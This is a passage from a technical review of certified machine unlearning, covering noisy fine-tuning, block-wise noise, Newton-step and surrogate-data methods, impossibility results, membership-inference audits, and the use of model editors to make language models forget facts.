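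The argument holds if its premises do, but it becomes much weaker as ε grows. At ε = 7.8, a 1% failure rate from the trained model places no limit on the failure rate from an untrained one. Dolgova and Stich also concede that the fourth premise can be false, because a small drop in the required reliability might save a lot of training. They present the result as a tension in worst-case guarantees rather than a strict impossibility.

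Koloskova and colleagues report that their method reached some accuracy levels in half the epochs (passes through the data) that retraining needed, counting the fine-tuning after the noise. Their guarantee could be tested by putting an untrained network through the same clipping, noise and fine-tuning. If the guarantee held at ε = 1, the untrained network should do almost as well, and the saving would then come from the procedure and not from anything the old model had learned. If the untrained network did much worse, the guarantee would have to be weaker than stated.

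This limit applies to any method that satisfies the first two premises, including one-shot noise and both clipping variants. It doesn't apply to Newton steps or rewind-to-delete, whose proofs use the fact that the trained and retrained models are related. Dolgova and Stich also use this fact. They replace the distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the two models, which they obtain from ten pairs of training runs. This reduces the noise, but the certificate then depends on the estimate being right, and a different kind of deletion request may require a new estimate.

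### The impossibility of retrain equivalence

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves an impossibility result for methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set and don't take the order of the model's training into account. The result doesn't rule out certified unlearning altogether, though the title might suggest it does. A common example of the methods it covers is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set.

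The proof concerns linear regression with more weights than training examples. Two models learn from the same two datasets in opposite orders, so they end up with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent then multiplies part of this difference at every step. If the models start 0.1 apart in a direction that the forget set affects, and each step increases the gap by 10%, they are almost 12 apart after 50 steps, so they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

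Retraining in two different orders would also produce two different models, but these would stay a fixed distance apart while the models unlearned by gradient ascent kept diverging. Gradient ascent would therefore still fail in the long run, even if each unlearned model had its own target. A stronger objection is that developers stop gradient ascent early, before it ruins the model. Yu and colleagues therefore tested brief unlearning with three methods of this kind on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which they had trained on the same four datasets in different orders. The change in accuracy on school maths problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Models also forgot more slowly when the forget set had come last in training.

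The result is therefore relevant to many practical methods for language models, but not to the certified methods described here. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use the retain set, prepare for unlearning during training, or rely on certified procedures with more access to the model or data. Noisy fine-tuning uses the retain set, the Newton step uses a Hessian, and rewind-to-delete uses both the retain set and a checkpoint.

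### Limits that don't depend on the method

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a more general limit for methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. Different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion. For example, if the model is the median of a set of numbers, the datasets {1, 5, 9} and {4, 5, 9} both produce 5. After the 9 is removed, the correct medians are 3 and 4.5. No method can determine which is correct from only the old median and the deleted number.

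This limit is more severe for some learning algorithms than for others. Radić and colleagues also show that a model must store a certain amount of information about its training data to handle arbitrary deletions in this way. A model designed for forget-only unlearning may therefore have to store more information about people's data than an ordinary model does.

Access to the retain set removes this obstacle, but other limits remain. Sekhari and colleagues defined a model's deletion capacity as the number of examples it can unlearn before its accuracy suffers. As *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) recounts, they proved that for some convex problems this capacity has an upper bound for every (ε, δ)-unlearning method, even one with access to all the retained data. They also showed that differentially private training achieves a certain capacity without a separate unlearning step.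 *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later established tight bounds on the capacity that approach can achieve. No comparably tight bound is known for large neural networks, so the proofs leave open whether certified unlearning at that scale is impossible or just beyond current methods.

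## Accuracy and cost of certified methods on neural networks

In experiments on small image classifiers, certified methods needed 6% to 50% less training than retraining from scratch, with the largest reductions at low accuracy levels. Among networks whose weights were all unlearned, the most accurate had values of ε so large that their certificates rule out very little. None of these networks in the main experiments combined a small ε with high accuracy and a large reduction in training.

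### Noisy fine-tuning on networks of up to 20,000 weights

Koloskova and colleagues tested both variants of noisy fine-tuning on two small networks. One classified the handwritten digits of MNIST with about 4,000 weights, and the other used about 20,000 to classify CIFAR-10's photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. They trained each network on all the data until it converged, then removed a random 10% of the images with a target of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. This took fewer than 100 noisy steps. They then continued training on the retained images without clipping or noise.

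The table shows how many epochs each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10. The one-shot baseline adds all its noise at once and then trains normally.

| Accuracy | Retraining | One-shot noise | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

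Gradient clipping and model clipping reach 40% accuracy eight epochs sooner than retraining, and 50% accuracy six or seven epochs sooner. Because the lead stops growing while the total number of epochs needed keeps rising, the relative saving falls from as much as 50% to between 20% and 23%. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that full retraining may still be the best choice for a developer with enough computing power. These accuracies are also low for CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10% and larger networks reach about 95%.

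The network stops working during the noisy phase, which is unsurprising because the noise is far larger than what remains of the old weights after regularisation. In one run with gradient clipping, accuracy fell to almost zero over 30 noisy steps, but within about one epoch of ordinary training it had overtaken that of a network retrained from scratch. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to useful information that survives in the weights.

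The one-shot baseline casts doubt on this explanation. At ε = 1, its noise is about 1,400 times as large as the clipped weights, so very little of the old model can remain. Yet the baseline reached 40% accuracy six epochs before retraining did, and the two better methods were only eight epochs ahead of retraining. Much of the saving in epochs may therefore come from the noise, if it gives the network a better random starting point than standard initialization does.

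The saving at ε = 1 is also uncertain because the noise listed for the CIFAR-10 experiment is only enough for an ε of about 7.8. Reaching ε = 1 would require more noise, which would probably slow the recovery.

### A public network with a small trained head

Koloskova and colleagues got much higher accuracy by limiting unlearning to a small part of a network. They took ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on the public ImageNet dataset, and replaced its last layer with a head of three new layers. They then trained only the head on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. As in Guo and colleagues' last-layer method, the frozen layers were trained only on public data, so the certificate covers the whole network.

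On CIFAR-10, noisy fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy in 9 epochs, about 10% fewer than retraining the head. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, 6% fewer than the 34 needed for retraining. The certified method worked well in this setting, but it was only slightly faster than retraining.

Differentially private training, whose guarantee weakens with each extra deletion, did much worse. On CIFAR-100, the privately trained head never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 epochs, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

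A developer could apply the same approach to a public language model by freezing it and training a few added layers on private records. The certificate would then cover the private records but not the documents used to train the public model. This would help a hospital that had fine-tuned a model on patient notes, but not Anna Berg if her web page was in the original training data.

### Adding the noise in blocks

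Dolgova and Stich tried noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, an image classifier with about 5.5 million weights and the same basic architecture as most language models. When the noisy phase began, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and it did not recover over the next 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

The two experiments allowed very different amounts of training, which may explain why the smaller network recovered quickly and ViT-Tiny did not. At 64 images per step, ViT-Tiny's 300 steps covered less than half an epoch of the 45,000 retained images. Koloskova and colleagues' network needed three or four epochs to reach even 30%. ViT-Tiny might also have recovered with more training, but this would have used up some of the time that unlearning is supposed to save.

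Dolgova and Stich address this by adding the noise to one part of the network at a time. They divide the space of possible weights into k blocks, which are sets of directions at right angles to one another. The method takes a few noisy steps in the first block while the others stay fixed, then moves to the next. After the last block, it fine-tunes all the weights without noise.

With four equal blocks, each step adds noise to only a quarter of the directions. The noise in each direction is as large as before, so the step's noise vector is half as long. After all four steps, every direction has received as much noise as in the standard method. The benefit presumably comes from the gradient steps in between, which let later blocks compensate for some of the damage to earlier ones. The privacy losses from the blocks add up, so the developer gives each block an equal share of the total. The limits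 on distance and gradient length are also smaller for each block, so the smaller share does not require more noise.

The clearest comparison used an MNIST network with 4.36 million weights and a request to delete every example of the digit 5. Both methods used the same ε and the same estimate of how far the deletion would move the weights.

| ε | Standard noisy fine-tuning | Block-wise | Retraining |
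|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 14.2% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| 90 | 34.8% | 88.5% | 89.3% |

The test images evidently include the deleted digit, which a model that has forgotten it will misclassify, so the best possible accuracy is about 91%. The block-wise method nearly matches retraining, while the standard method barely works.

On ViT-Tiny at ε = 50, accuracy with four blocks fell to 42% during the noisy phase and finished at 89.9%. The whole process took about 91 seconds, including about two for the noisy steps. At ε = 30, accuracy fell to 21%, almost as low as in the standard run, but still finished at 89.3%. Using more blocks didn't help. With 32 blocks at ε = 50, the final accuracy was 89.6% and the process took 108 seconds. How the blocks were formed also made little difference, as random directions, random groups of weights and groups of whole layers all finished between 89.5% and 90%.

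These guarantees are weak. At ε = 30, a property that occurs in only one in ten trillion models from the reference procedure could occur in almost every unlearned model. The experiments show that block-wise noise preserves accuracy far better than standard noise at the same ε, but not that it does so at an ε near 1.

Dolgova and Stich started both their ViT-Tiny and its retrained version from public weights pretrained on ImageNet. A developer could go back to those weights, which contain nothing from the forget set, and fine-tune them on the retained images for 91 seconds. This would achieve ε = 0. The retrained model was trained for 50 epochs, so its final accuracy doesn't show how much the certified method improves on this shorter fine-tuning.

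### Estimating how far a deletion moves the weights

Dolgova and Stich replace the worst-case distance in the standard proof with an estimate of the distance between the trained and retrained models, based on ten pairs of training runs. The two runs in each pair have the same starting weights, random seeds and data order, but one uses retained examples in place of the deleted ones. The estimate is a cautious summary of the ten distances between the final weights, such as a high quantile. For ViT-Tiny with a random 10% of the data deleted, it was 0.25.

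The certificate holds only if the true distance is within the estimate, and ten pairs can't establish this with much confidence. If the developer uses the largest of the ten distances, the chance that an eleventh pair would exceed it is about 9%, compared with a δ of 0.001% in most of these experiments. A safety margin would reduce the risk, but ten pairs give little indication of how large it should be. In tests on ViT-Tiny, raising the estimate by up to about 30% hardly affected the final accuracy, while larger increases eventually reduced it.

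The estimate also depends on which data is deleted. On MNIST, it was 0.5 for a random 10% of the images but 3 for all images of one digit. If a developer calibrated the method on random deletions and then received requests from one distinct group of people, the true distance could be several times the estimate.

If an estimate turns out to be too low, the developer doesn't have to repeat the unlearning, because Dolgova and Stich prove that the same run still has a certificate, but with a larger ε. By their formulas, doubling the distance would raise ε from 50 to about 140.

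Ten pairs also require 20 full training runs, so calibration takes far more compute than retraining once. Dolgova and Stich calibrate before any request arrives, which makes sense if the developer expects to reuse the estimate many times. For a large language model, even one extra training run would be a serious obstacle.

The approach did not give a meaningful guarantee for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The estimated distance was 50, which is 200 times the distance for ViT-Tiny, and the total ε was 165,000, so the factor e^ε has more than 71,000 digits. The distance is probably large because the ResNet-18 started from random weights and trained for 182 epochs with a high learning rate, whereas the ViT-Tiny models started from the same public weights and trained more gently. Dolgova and Stich found that the learning rate could noticeably change the distance on MNIST even when accuracy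 stayed similar. They suggest saving earlier checkpoints, when the model may already be accurate and the distance still small.

The ResNet-18 results are good even without the certificate. Across ten experiments, each deleting a different CIFAR-10 class, the block-wise method averaged 83.8% test accuracy in 48 seconds, compared with 85.3% in 44 minutes for retraining. At this ε, however, the results are evidence for a fast heuristic, not for certified unlearning.

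Several heuristic methods score higher in the same comparison, but the gap is probably much smaller than it looks. SalUN, for example, scores 95.1% after removing class 5. A model that gets every image of one class wrong can't score more than about 90% on a balanced ten-class test, so SalUN's score must exclude the deleted class. The retrained and block-wise scores seem to include it, and excluding it would raise them to about 95% and 93%.

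### Requests that come from one group

Deletion requests may be concentrated in one country, one group of users or one sensitive topic. Fulfilling them then changes the mix of the remaining data as well as the amount. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) studies how this affects methods based on Newton steps. Such a deletion can move the true minimum to a region where the step's quadratic approximation no longer fits the loss. The error bound then becomes loose, and the method has to add more noise.

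The method instead takes several shorter steps and fits a new parabola after each one. Every step must stay within a trust region, a small area where the fit should be reliable. If the loss falls much less than predicted, the method rejects the step and shrinks the region. Like some earlier methods for neural networks, it adds a damping term to the Hessian so that the loss behaves as if it were convex nearby. It computes only the Hessian's effect on particular vectors, rather than the whole Hessian.

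The experiments used one three-layer network for MNIST and another for CIFAR-10. The score was micro F1, which equals accuracy when every image has exactly one label.

| Dataset | Method | Retrained | Unlearned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Single damped Newton step | 96.77 | 92.59 | 4.18 |
| MNIST | Trust region | 96.02 | 94.65 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single damped Newton step | 78.43 | 69.15 | 9.28 |
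| CIFAR-10 | Trust region | 76.79 | 73.64 | 3.15 |

On CIFAR-10, the trust region cuts the gap to retraining by two thirds. Part of this reduction comes from the retrained model in the trust-region row scoring 1.6 points lower, as Guo and Cao acknowledge. The unlearned model still scores 4.5 points higher with the trust region, which is a clear improvement.

The proof assumes that the damped loss is convex at every point the method reaches, and it needs a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Guo and Cao estimate this limit from the model's curvature. As with Dolgova and Stich's distance, too low an estimate could lead to too little noise.

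### Unlearning without the original data

A company that obtained its model from somebody else may never have had the retain set. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, replace it with surrogate data, a different dataset with similar statistics. The company still needs access to the examples it wants the model to forget.

The method takes a single Newton step, which requires the gradient and Hessian for the retained data. The gradient can be computed from the forget set alone, as in Guo and colleagues' method. The method estimates the Hessian from the surrogate data and subtracts the forget set's contribution. It then adds noise, and it needs more noise when the surrogate data is less similar to the original data.

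In most of the experiments, Basaran and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from ResNet-18 and then removed 10% of the data. When the surrogate data closely matched the original CIFAR-10 data, the unlearned model scored 77.2% on test images, compared with 76.9% for retraining and 77.3% for the same method with access to the original data. They also tested photographs of dog breeds and a general image collection with 256 categories. Across all three datasets, each tested with three degrees of mismatch between surrogate and original, the unlearned model's accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points below that of the retrained model.

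A linear classifier is an easy case because its loss can be convex, as the theorem requires. A network with two convolutional layers and a linear layer scored about as well as retraining (80.5% against 80.3%), but such networks generally don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Basaran and colleagues also tune the constants in their noise formula for each experiment, which they say may make the certification approximate. They can't measure the mismatch without the original data, so they estimate it from the trained model. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that unlearning can preserve accuracy without the original data than that the stated ε is correct.

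### Certified unlearning on text

At least one study of certified methods has used text. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) examined model clipping, rewind-to-delete and several heuristic methods, with experiments on CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare text. To measure leakage, they had to repeat training and unlearning many times, which is practical only for models that need little compute to train. The study doesn't establish that certified unlearning works for large language models, and Lizzo and Heck still list formal guarantees among the open problems in their 2026 survey of unlearning for such models.

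Exact methods have also worked on small text classifiers. *IDSISA* (Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sharding method SISA. It groups examples by their estimated influence, which concentrates deletions in fewer shards, and uses unaffected shards to help teach the retrained ones. The experiments used film-review classifiers with 3.1 and 4.2 million weights and trained each whole model, unlike the ResNet-18 experiments, which froze the body. After a single deletion request, the retrained shards are exactly free of the deleted data, but the final model may not match one trained without this teaching.

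For the larger text model, deleting data took 93 seconds, compared with 138 seconds for the original training. On CIFAR-10, the same method took 81 minutes to delete data and the original training took 66, so retraining all the shards would have been faster. Deeraj S K and colleagues report a speedup of roughly six to seven times for CIFAR-10 by comparing deletion with a full retraining that takes eight to ten hours.

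### Model sizes compared with MEND

The largest model in the 2021 MEND experiments had 11 billion parameters. The table compares it with the main certified experiments.

| Method | Network | Parameters | What the method could change | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 network | 20,000 | Everything | 1 (stated) |
| Noisy fine-tuning | ResNet-18 with a new head | About 11 million, plus the head | The head | 1 (stated) |
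| Block-wise noise | MNIST network | 4.36 million | Everything | 30 to 90 |
| Block-wise noise | ViT-Tiny | About 5.5 million | Everything | 30 to 90 |
| Block-wise noise | ResNet-18 | About 11 million | Everything | 165,000 |
| MEND | T5-XXL | 11 billion | Selected matrices | None |

The MEND model is about 550,000 times as large as the CIFAR-10 network, 2,000 times as large as ViT-Tiny and 1,000 times as large as ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 ratio is the least informative, because the method either changed only the head or had a meaningless ε.

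These ratios compare the scale of the experiments, not the methods' results. MEND's edit success of 89% on T5-XXL measures only the model's answers, whereas a certified method must account for every weight that the forget set may have influenced. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same model and forget set, then measure both the model's answers and any remaining traces of the forget set.

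The two methods also scale differently. A trained MEND needs only the corrected example, while noisy fine-tuning needs further training on the retain set to repair the damage from the noise. Large language models often see most of their training text only once or a few times, so even one epoch of repair could take about as much compute as training the model again. For certified unlearning to be practical at that scale, the model would have to recover after training on a small fraction of the original text.

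## Audits of unlearning by membership inference

To audit an unlearning method, an auditor runs it many times, guesses from each resulting model which data the method was supposed to remove, and converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited certified and heuristic methods this way in July 2026. A high bound is strong evidence that traces of the data remain, but a bound near zero is much weaker evidence that they are gone, because poor guessing also produces a low bound. The bounds for certified methods were near zero, but they came from a version of the test that could hardly have returned a bound above 3.

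### From guesses to a bound

The auditor sets aside a pool of training data and divides it into batches. In each run, a model trains on the retain set and a random half of the batches, and the unlearning method then removes that half. The auditor sees only the unlearned model's outputs and guesses which batches were used in training. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be right half the time, because every choice of batches would lead to the same distribution of models.

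Suppose there are six batches, and so 20 ways to choose three of them. An auditor with no information names the right choice in 5% of runs. If a method achieves some ε with δ = 0, the models for each choice are within ε of a common reference, so the models for any two choices are within 2ε of each other. The auditor can then be right with a probability of at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19),

which is 28% at ε = 1. An auditor who does much better than that over many runs has evidence that ε is above 1. The reported bound is the largest ε at which such a good result would have had a probability of at most 5%, which gives 95% confidence that the true ε is higher.

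With more batches, the auditor gets credit for each correct guess and may abstain when unsure. Abstaining helps up to a point. For gradient ascent on a pool of 4,500 images, the bound was 67 with 4,000 guesses, 90 with 2,000 and 30 with 200.

To calibrate the test, the auditor first trains and unlearns 50 times with known halves of the image pool. For each image, it records the unlearned model's confidence in the correct label, then fits one bell curve to the runs that included the image and another to the runs that didn't. In the real test, it checks which curve better fits the confidence it observes. With six batches, it can instead fit separate curves for each of the 20 possible halves, which detects weaker signals but takes 1,000 calibration runs and another 100 for the test. Each run took 45 to 60 minutes on a network with roughly 270,000 weights. The auditor also knows the initial weights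 and the order of the training data, which most real attackers don't.

An audit can give a large bound on ε even when an attacker could not easily detect any particular person's image. In most of the CIFAR-100 audits, each batch was a single image and the auditor made 3,000 guesses. By the test's formula, getting 66% of them right gives a bound of about 80. That success rate is modest for any one image, since even a certificate with ε = 1 would allow 73% in a simple two-way test. The bound is high because ε covers the whole forget set at once, so the evidence from thousands of slightly informative guesses adds up.

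### Results on images and text

For CIFAR-100, Sarmasarkar and colleagues kept 40,500 images as the retain set. In the uniform split, they chose the forget pool at random. In the adversarial split, the pool and the retain set came from largely different classes. For the Shakespeare text, the pool was the lines of 33 of 300 speaking roles. The model was a network with about 825,000 weights that predicts the next character.

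| Method | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, adversarial | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (certified) | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating descent and ascent | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.42 |
| Hessian-based | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

Rewind-to-delete, the other certified method, had higher bounds than model clipping, but they were still small.

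The adversarial split also shows that a model can stop giving the old answers but still carry traces of the data. After dozens of epochs on other classes, networks that had gone through heuristic unlearning labelled only about 3% of the forgotten images correctly. The bounds for fine-tuning and gradient ascent were still 84 and 86, because the network's exact confidence in the correct label, which a test of its answers alone would miss, still depended on which images it had seen.

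### The Hessian-based certificate

The highest bound, 142.5, belongs to a method that was published with a certificate. Sarmasarkar and colleagues explain that its proof requires a convex loss, which this network doesn't have. But Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, make no such assumption, and their stated aim was to do without it. They make three others:

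- The gradient and the Hessian change no faster than known rates, L and M.
- Training keeps the length of the weight vector below a fixed limit.
- The damping term λ, which the method adds to the Hessian, is larger than the Hessian's own norm.

The audit paper misstates the assumption, but it is almost certainly right that the proof doesn't cover the audited network. The audit used a λ of 0.0005. Zhang and colleagues used 200 for a CIFAR-10 network, and they measured a Hessian norm of about 12 even on a simple network for MNIST digits.

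Zhang and colleagues also depart from their theorem. On the MNIST network, they used λ = 1, well below the norm they measured, and set L and M to 1 by hand because the true values are hard to find. They then chose a noise level that preserved accuracy and calculated ε afterwards, getting values between 100 and 5,000 with δ between 0.1 and 1. At δ = 1, the definition permits anything. For the CIFAR-10 network, their formula and listed settings actually give an ε of about 100,000 at δ = 0.1.

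The audit doesn't refute the published certificate, both because the certificate guaranteed almost nothing and because the audit assumes δ = 0. A method that relies on Gaussian noise generally has no finite ε at δ = 0, because the tails of the noise make some outcomes vastly more probable under one model than under another. Sarmasarkar and colleagues derive a version of the test for δ above zero, but with 3,000 guesses on 4,500 images it becomes useless even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

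The 142.5 is much more convincing as evidence of poor forgetting, because simpler measurements agree with it. In the audit, the network labelled 67% of the forgotten images correctly and 51% of the test images. With a uniform split, a retrained network would score about the same on both. In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, unlearning lowered the score on forgotten images from 87.97 to 87.83, while retraining lowered it to 82.67. The distance to the retrained weights was 26.17 whether λ was 1,000 or 10,000, although the larger value makes the step far shorter, so the step apparently brings the network hardly any closer to the retrained one.

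Despite these problems, the survey *SoK* (2026) lists inverse-Hessian methods among the certified approaches for deep networks. But *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024), which covers a related method, acknowledges that no popular non-convex problem is known to meet all the conditions of its theorem.

More noise lowers the bound but also reduces accuracy. With five times as much noise, the bound fell to 28.5 and accuracy on test images fell from 51% to 42%. With ten times as much, the bound was 0.20 and accuracy was only 19%.

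### Bounds near zero

For model clipping, the audit's bound on ε stayed at about 0 as the certified ε went from 1 to 100,000. A certificate with ε = 100,000 gives no useful guarantee, and the audit can't show whether the method forgets far better than its proof can establish. With six batches, even an auditor who named the right choice in all 100 runs would have obtained a bound of only about 3.2, so the audit could not distinguish a true ε of 5 from one of 100,000. (Sarmasarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 4.00 for ten runs, but this seems to be the limit on 2ε, so the limit on ε would be 2.00.)

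Batch size alone can change the result enormously. The best bounds for gradient ascent on CIFAR-100 were:

| Batches in the pool | Images per batch | Best bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 1 | 90.1 |
| 450 | 10 | 65.2 |
| 45 | 100 | 13.3 |
| 9 | 500 | 1.3 |

The paper reports a sharp separation between certified and uncertified methods, but it audited the certified ones with batches of 750 images and the others with single images. On nearly equal terms, the contrast is between 0 and 1.3, rather than between 0 and 80 or more. The stated reason for the large batches is that certified methods leave too weak a signal in small ones. That may well be true, but auditing both kinds of method at the same batch size would have supported the claim better.

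The amount of clipping and noise is a separate reason to think that model clipping did forget. In the setting with ε = 100,000, each step clips the weight vector to a length of 0.225 and adds noise of 0.001 to every weight. Over 270,000 weights, that noise has a length of about 0.52. Clipping the sum back to 0.225 shrinks what remains of the old weights to about 40% of its size, so ten steps leave roughly 0.01%, and this setting prescribes 4,041 steps. The certificate is weak because the proof has to allow for the worst case. The low bound is probably right, but this arithmetic is better evidence for it than the audit is.

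In other cases, a low bound is harder to trust. The paper also tried a variant of model clipping with noise only about 1% of the length of the clipped weights, far too little for a certificate. Auditing each batch separately gave bounds of 0.112 and 0.007 after the first step, when the network had probably forgotten very little. For rewind-to-delete, the proof requires gradients on the full dataset, and training that way produced a network with about 4% accuracy, which had learned too little to have much to forget.

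Gradient ascent on Shakespeare has no certificate, yet its bound was 0.17. The test could return higher values, since it gave 16 for fine-tuning on the same text. The bound may be low because the ascent was stronger there. Its learning rate was 0.05, compared with 0.001 on CIFAR-100, where adding ascent to fine-tuning made almost no difference. An uncertified method may therefore sometimes forget well, but nothing guarantees that it would do so for a different forget set or against a better attack.

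### Controls with convex losses

Sarmasarkar and colleagues recognised that their low bounds could reflect a weak audit, so they ran controls on two much simpler procedures. One was a noisy Newton step on a model with a single weight and a cubic loss. The other was output perturbation, which clips the weights of a linear regression and adds noise once. In the main version of these controls, the auditor saw the weights themselves and had to distinguish between only two cases.

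| Certified ε | Bound for the Newton step | Bound for output perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 10.20 |
| 800 | 10.20 | Not tested |

The highest value this test could return was 10.20. The bound rises with the certified ε, as it should, but stays well below the certified value. Part of the gap arises because the procedure added more noise than this case needed. In the Newton experiment, the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights was at most 22% of what the proof allows for. With a logistic loss, it was only 0.003% of the allowed distance, so the resulting bound of 0 reflects good unlearning and an overcautious proof.

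These controls show that the conversion from guesses to a bound can work. They don't show how much the auditor missed on neural networks, because there it had only outputs to work with and had to choose among 20 possibilities. The 200,000 test points were also random draws from bell curves fitted to 50 models for each case, so the stated confidence depends on how well those curves fit. A more direct control would be to skip the unlearning step and audit the untouched network with six batches. If that bound were also near zero, the zeros for model clipping would be very weak evidence of successful unlearning.

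### The data that stays

Audits usually examine only the forgotten data. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, also examined the retained data. They applied three heuristic unlearning methods to networks trained with differential privacy. The networks were ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with privacy limits of ε = 2 and ε = 6. (One figure caption says 4.)

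To measure the risk to each image, Gu and colleagues trained 500 models on random halves of the data. They compared how often an attack flagged the image in models trained on it and in models trained without it. Differential privacy limits the logarithm of the ratio of these rates to roughly ε.

In the private networks, every forgotten image became safer after unlearning. In ordinary networks, most did, but a small share became easier to detect. More worryingly, some retained images exceeded the privacy limit after other people's data was deleted. This happened more often when the deleted images had been the most exposed. Gu and colleagues connect it to the "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most exposed records exposes the next layer of records.

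The cause may also be simpler, since the privacy guarantee covers only the original, noisy training run. If an unlearning method then trains on the retained images again without adding noise, the guarantee no longer covers the resulting model. The same applies to the repair phase of noisy fine-tuning, whose certificate protects only the people whose data is removed.

The failure rates are less certain. In places, the paper compares the ratio with ε, when it should compare the ratio's logarithm. Setting ε = 2 allows a ratio of up to 7.4, so an image with a ratio of 3 would wrongly count as a violation. The paper also picks the attack threshold that gives each image its highest ratio, based on about 250 models trained with the image and 250 without. Across tens of thousands of images, some would exceed the limit by chance alone.

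### Attack scores and the retrained model

Few studies convert an attack's guesses into an ε. Most report the attack's accuracy or its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random forgotten example above a random unseen one. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) object that these scores depend on the choice of attack and on how the tester splits the data. A model retrained without the forgotten examples has, by definition, unlearned them perfectly, but it may not get the best score.

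On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report an attack AUC of 88.7% against the retrained network and 87.2% against the one unlearned with their method. Taken literally, these scores mean that the retrained network leaks more about the deleted images, even though it never saw them. Their explanation is that the attack learned from retrained models and therefore works best on those. This type of attack also has access to the original model, so its score doesn't measure only what remains in the new one.

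In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Tu and colleagues, a network with no unlearning applied ranked above all six approximate unlearning methods by ordinary AUC when training had no privacy protection. A developer who relied on this metric would have wrongly concluded that leaving the network unchanged removed the data's influence better than any of these methods.

Their proposed remedy borrows from the games that cryptographers use to define security. An adversary receives the unlearned model and examples from either the forget set or an equally large set of unseen data, and must guess which set the examples came from. The tester then swaps the two sets, repeats the training and unlearning, and averages the adversary's advantage over both rounds. If an attack tends to label pictures of cats "forgotten" and the forget set happens to contain more cats, the attack looks successful in the first round,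 but the same bias makes it less accurate in the second. For a retrained model, the two rounds cancel, so the advantage is always zero. The version published at NeurIPS, *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2025), keeps this design.

The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoids the same bias by choosing at random which batches enter training. A poor attack can make the audit's bound too low, but it can't make a well-unlearned model look leaky more than 5% of the time, the error rate that the confidence level allows.

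The swap corrects the zero point of the scale but doesn't strengthen the attack. On a scale where 1 means no detectable trace, retraining scored 0.993 and the best approximate method 0.888. The untouched network still scored 0.587, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to the weakness of current attacks. They also prove that a certificate limits the adversary's advantage, but the limit is useful only for small ε. It is about 0.10 at ε = 0.1 and reaches 1, the highest possible advantage, at about ε = 1.1.

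These tests also do not search for the forget set that is hardest to remove. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) defines a similar game and deliberately leaves out forget sets chosen by the adversary, because it aims to measure leakage on ordinary data. A certificate has to hold for every forget set, including sets of unusual records that are hard to remove.

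## Experiments that use model editors to unlearn

A developer can use a model editor for unlearning by having it replace the model's answer with a refusal. In trials on language models with about 7 billion parameters, some editors suppressed a few dozen facts about as well as methods designed for unlearning, but the results varied widely across models and datasets. In a separate comparison with a retrained model, only two editors passed the main statistical test. One badly damaged the model's answers to other questions, and the second left the weights unchanged. Neither comparison included MEND.

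### Replacing an answer with a refusal

A model editor needs a question and a new answer, but an erasure request specifies only what to forget. Li and colleagues use a refusal such as "I don't know" as the new answer. To erase Anna Berg's address, the developer would pair "Where does Anna Berg live?" with a refusal and run the editor as usual. Li and colleagues reason that an unlearned model should respond to questions about the forgotten data as the original model does to questions about things it never saw, and that developers usually train chat models to admit ignorance in such cases. But chat models also guess, so a retrained model wouldn't always refuse.

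Other papers try different targets. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) compares three: the word "dummy", a wrong answer, and an "avoidant" answer that mentions the topic and then turns to something else, such as a famous novel by another author. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the end-of-text marker, so that the model stops without answering. *REVS* (2024) includes a version of MEMIT that lowers the probability of the sensitive tokens instead of inserting a new answer. MEMIT needs a named subject, which an email address in the middle of a message may not have, so this version uses the last few characters before the address as the subject.

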